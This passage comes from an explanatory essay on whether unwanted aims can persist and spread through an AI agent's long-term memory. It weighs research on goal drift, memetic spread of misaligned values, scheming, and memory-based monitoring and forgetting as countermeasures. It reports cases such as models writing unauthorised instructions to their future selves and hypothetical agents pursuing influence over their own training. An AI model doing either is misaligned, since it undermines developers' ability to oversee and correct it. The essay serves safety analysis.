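Another long-running test is also a reason not to blame memory too quickly. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered, but these failures had no clear connection with how full the context window was.

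*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest measurement of an aim persisting in memory. Five of eight unwanted aims in a growing memory remained effective through 100 unrelated sessions, while the three most harmful faded. Every session loaded the memory automatically, so an aim can evidently last without being reinforced by retrieval.

The booking example covers two years, and evidence over longer periods is scarce. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that public evidence is much stronger for agents completing limited tasks than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months.

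### Why some researchers worry about aims that outlast a task

The cost aim could waste money or annoy customers, but an agent might also acquire a more ambitious aim, such as gaining influence over how its developer trains future models. An agent with such a long-term aim would have a reason to make later sessions share it. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control, argues in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that these aims could therefore spread through long-term memory even if they arose only rarely.

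Testing before release might miss an early aim that persists in memory. Developers could build an artificial memory store as large as a real one, but they could not easily reproduce the months of use that determine which records a real store keeps. Seth Herd argues more generally in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent's beliefs and behaviour can change as it accumulates memories. A model that passed its original tests may then behave differently without being retrained.

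Retrieval reinforcement could help an early aim persist even if the agent never intended to preserve it. The survival calculation favours memories that match the most queries, and an ambitious aim may be relevant to many tasks. "Obtain more computing power" could bear on almost any technical project, while "use the Frankfurt server" applies to only a few. If the first aim also led the agent to write more notes about computing power, those notes would give later searches more ways to find the aim. This is the best reason to take reinforcement seriously as a safety issue, but researchers have not tested all these steps together.

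An aim could also spread between copies of a model that share a memory. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists persistent memory among several ways an ambitious aim might do so. In a related setting, OpenAI found that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into summaries passed to later contexts, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026).

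Even researchers who take the threat seriously describe the memory-store version as speculative. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers spread during use the most plausible near-term way for a model to begin working consistently against its developers, but it judged this quite unlikely for the models of the time because they were not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. It mentions stores searched by embedding only as a possible future route. The judgement about capabilities may soon be out of date, but better models would not make up for the lack of direct evidence about reinforcement.

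### Persistence without deception

An agent can pursue an outdated aim openly. The booking agent might tell the operator that it chose a slower server to keep costs below last year's, and the operator could correct it. Deception would require the agent to hide the aim or mislead the operator about its reasons. A clock reset, an access count or a forgetting curve would not make it do either.

Persistence could still make an existing deception more dangerous. Arike and colleagues cite Carlsmith's 2023 work on scheming (an AI system hiding its aims to gain power) and note that the risk grows when a model can follow a deceptive goal coherently for a long time. A memory store might help an agent do this by reminding it of the goal in each session. It would also leave a written record of the goal that someone could find, unless the agent disguised it. A high access count is therefore evidence that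 an aim keeps returning, but not that the agent is hiding it.

### Why an early aim may have little effect

Many stores don't rank a memory higher for having been retrieved before, and in those that do, similarity to the query often limits how much past retrievals can raise its rank. The cost aim would have its best chance on questions where it was already almost as relevant as any other memory. Past retrievals can matter more when the bonus for them is strong or the shortlist is crowded, as Mem0's penicillin test showed.

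Operators can also counter an old aim simply by stating the current one in the system prompt. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested mostly kept to a stated goal under pressure, and Arike and colleagues found that more explicit wording significantly reduced drift in every model they tested. This can fail, as the reversal experiment showed, but several models passed that test without difficulty. An old aim that the model sees occasionally in a list of retrieved records would usually have less influence than current instructions that it sees every time.

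Selection among written memories may also be too weak to produce dangerous aims. In a discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread*, one commenter argues that this selection is less intense and more benign than reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The commenter thinks that if training did not produce a desire for power, memory very likely would not either, and that careless work and cheating are more likely to spread first. This seems right about how ambitious aims originate, but it is less reassuring about ordinary instructions like the cost limit, because an operator has already written them and they only need to remain in the store.

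Written memories are also easier to inspect than a model's internal workings. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* notes that unwanted aims must pass through channels such as summaries, memory files and shared code, which developers could monitor, although monitoring all of them would take a lot of resources. Redwood Research suggests looking for unusual patterns in how often agents refer to something. A store that favors frequently retrieved memories already collects some of this information, so its access counts could help an operator decide which old aims to review.

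An aim stored in memory can cause serious harm only if the agent has the authority to act on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes lasting memory from lasting authority, such as credentials that remain valid after a task ends. If the booking agent needs fresh approval to change servers, it cannot change them on its own, even if it keeps retrieving the cost aim.

Forgetting can be a safety measure. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang et al., 2026) describes a system that gradually weakens records planted by an attacker while preserving legitimate ones.

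But weakening all old aims would also remove instructions that people still want the agent to follow. Helwig cites evidence that repeated summarising can erase safety constraints from an agent's context, and a store that strengthens frequently retrieved records might preserve some of those constraints. In discussing goal drift, Menon and colleagues note that an agent that holds firmly to its goals is more dependable but may also be harder to correct.

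Reinforcement is a poor way to protect safety constraints, however, because some of the most important ones rarely apply. The company might tell its agent never to delete customer records without a backup, and the agent might need this instruction only twice a year. In the survival model, the program would almost certainly delete the instruction, while the cost aim would have a better than even chance of lasting. An operator who wants the instruction to last should put it in the system prompt.
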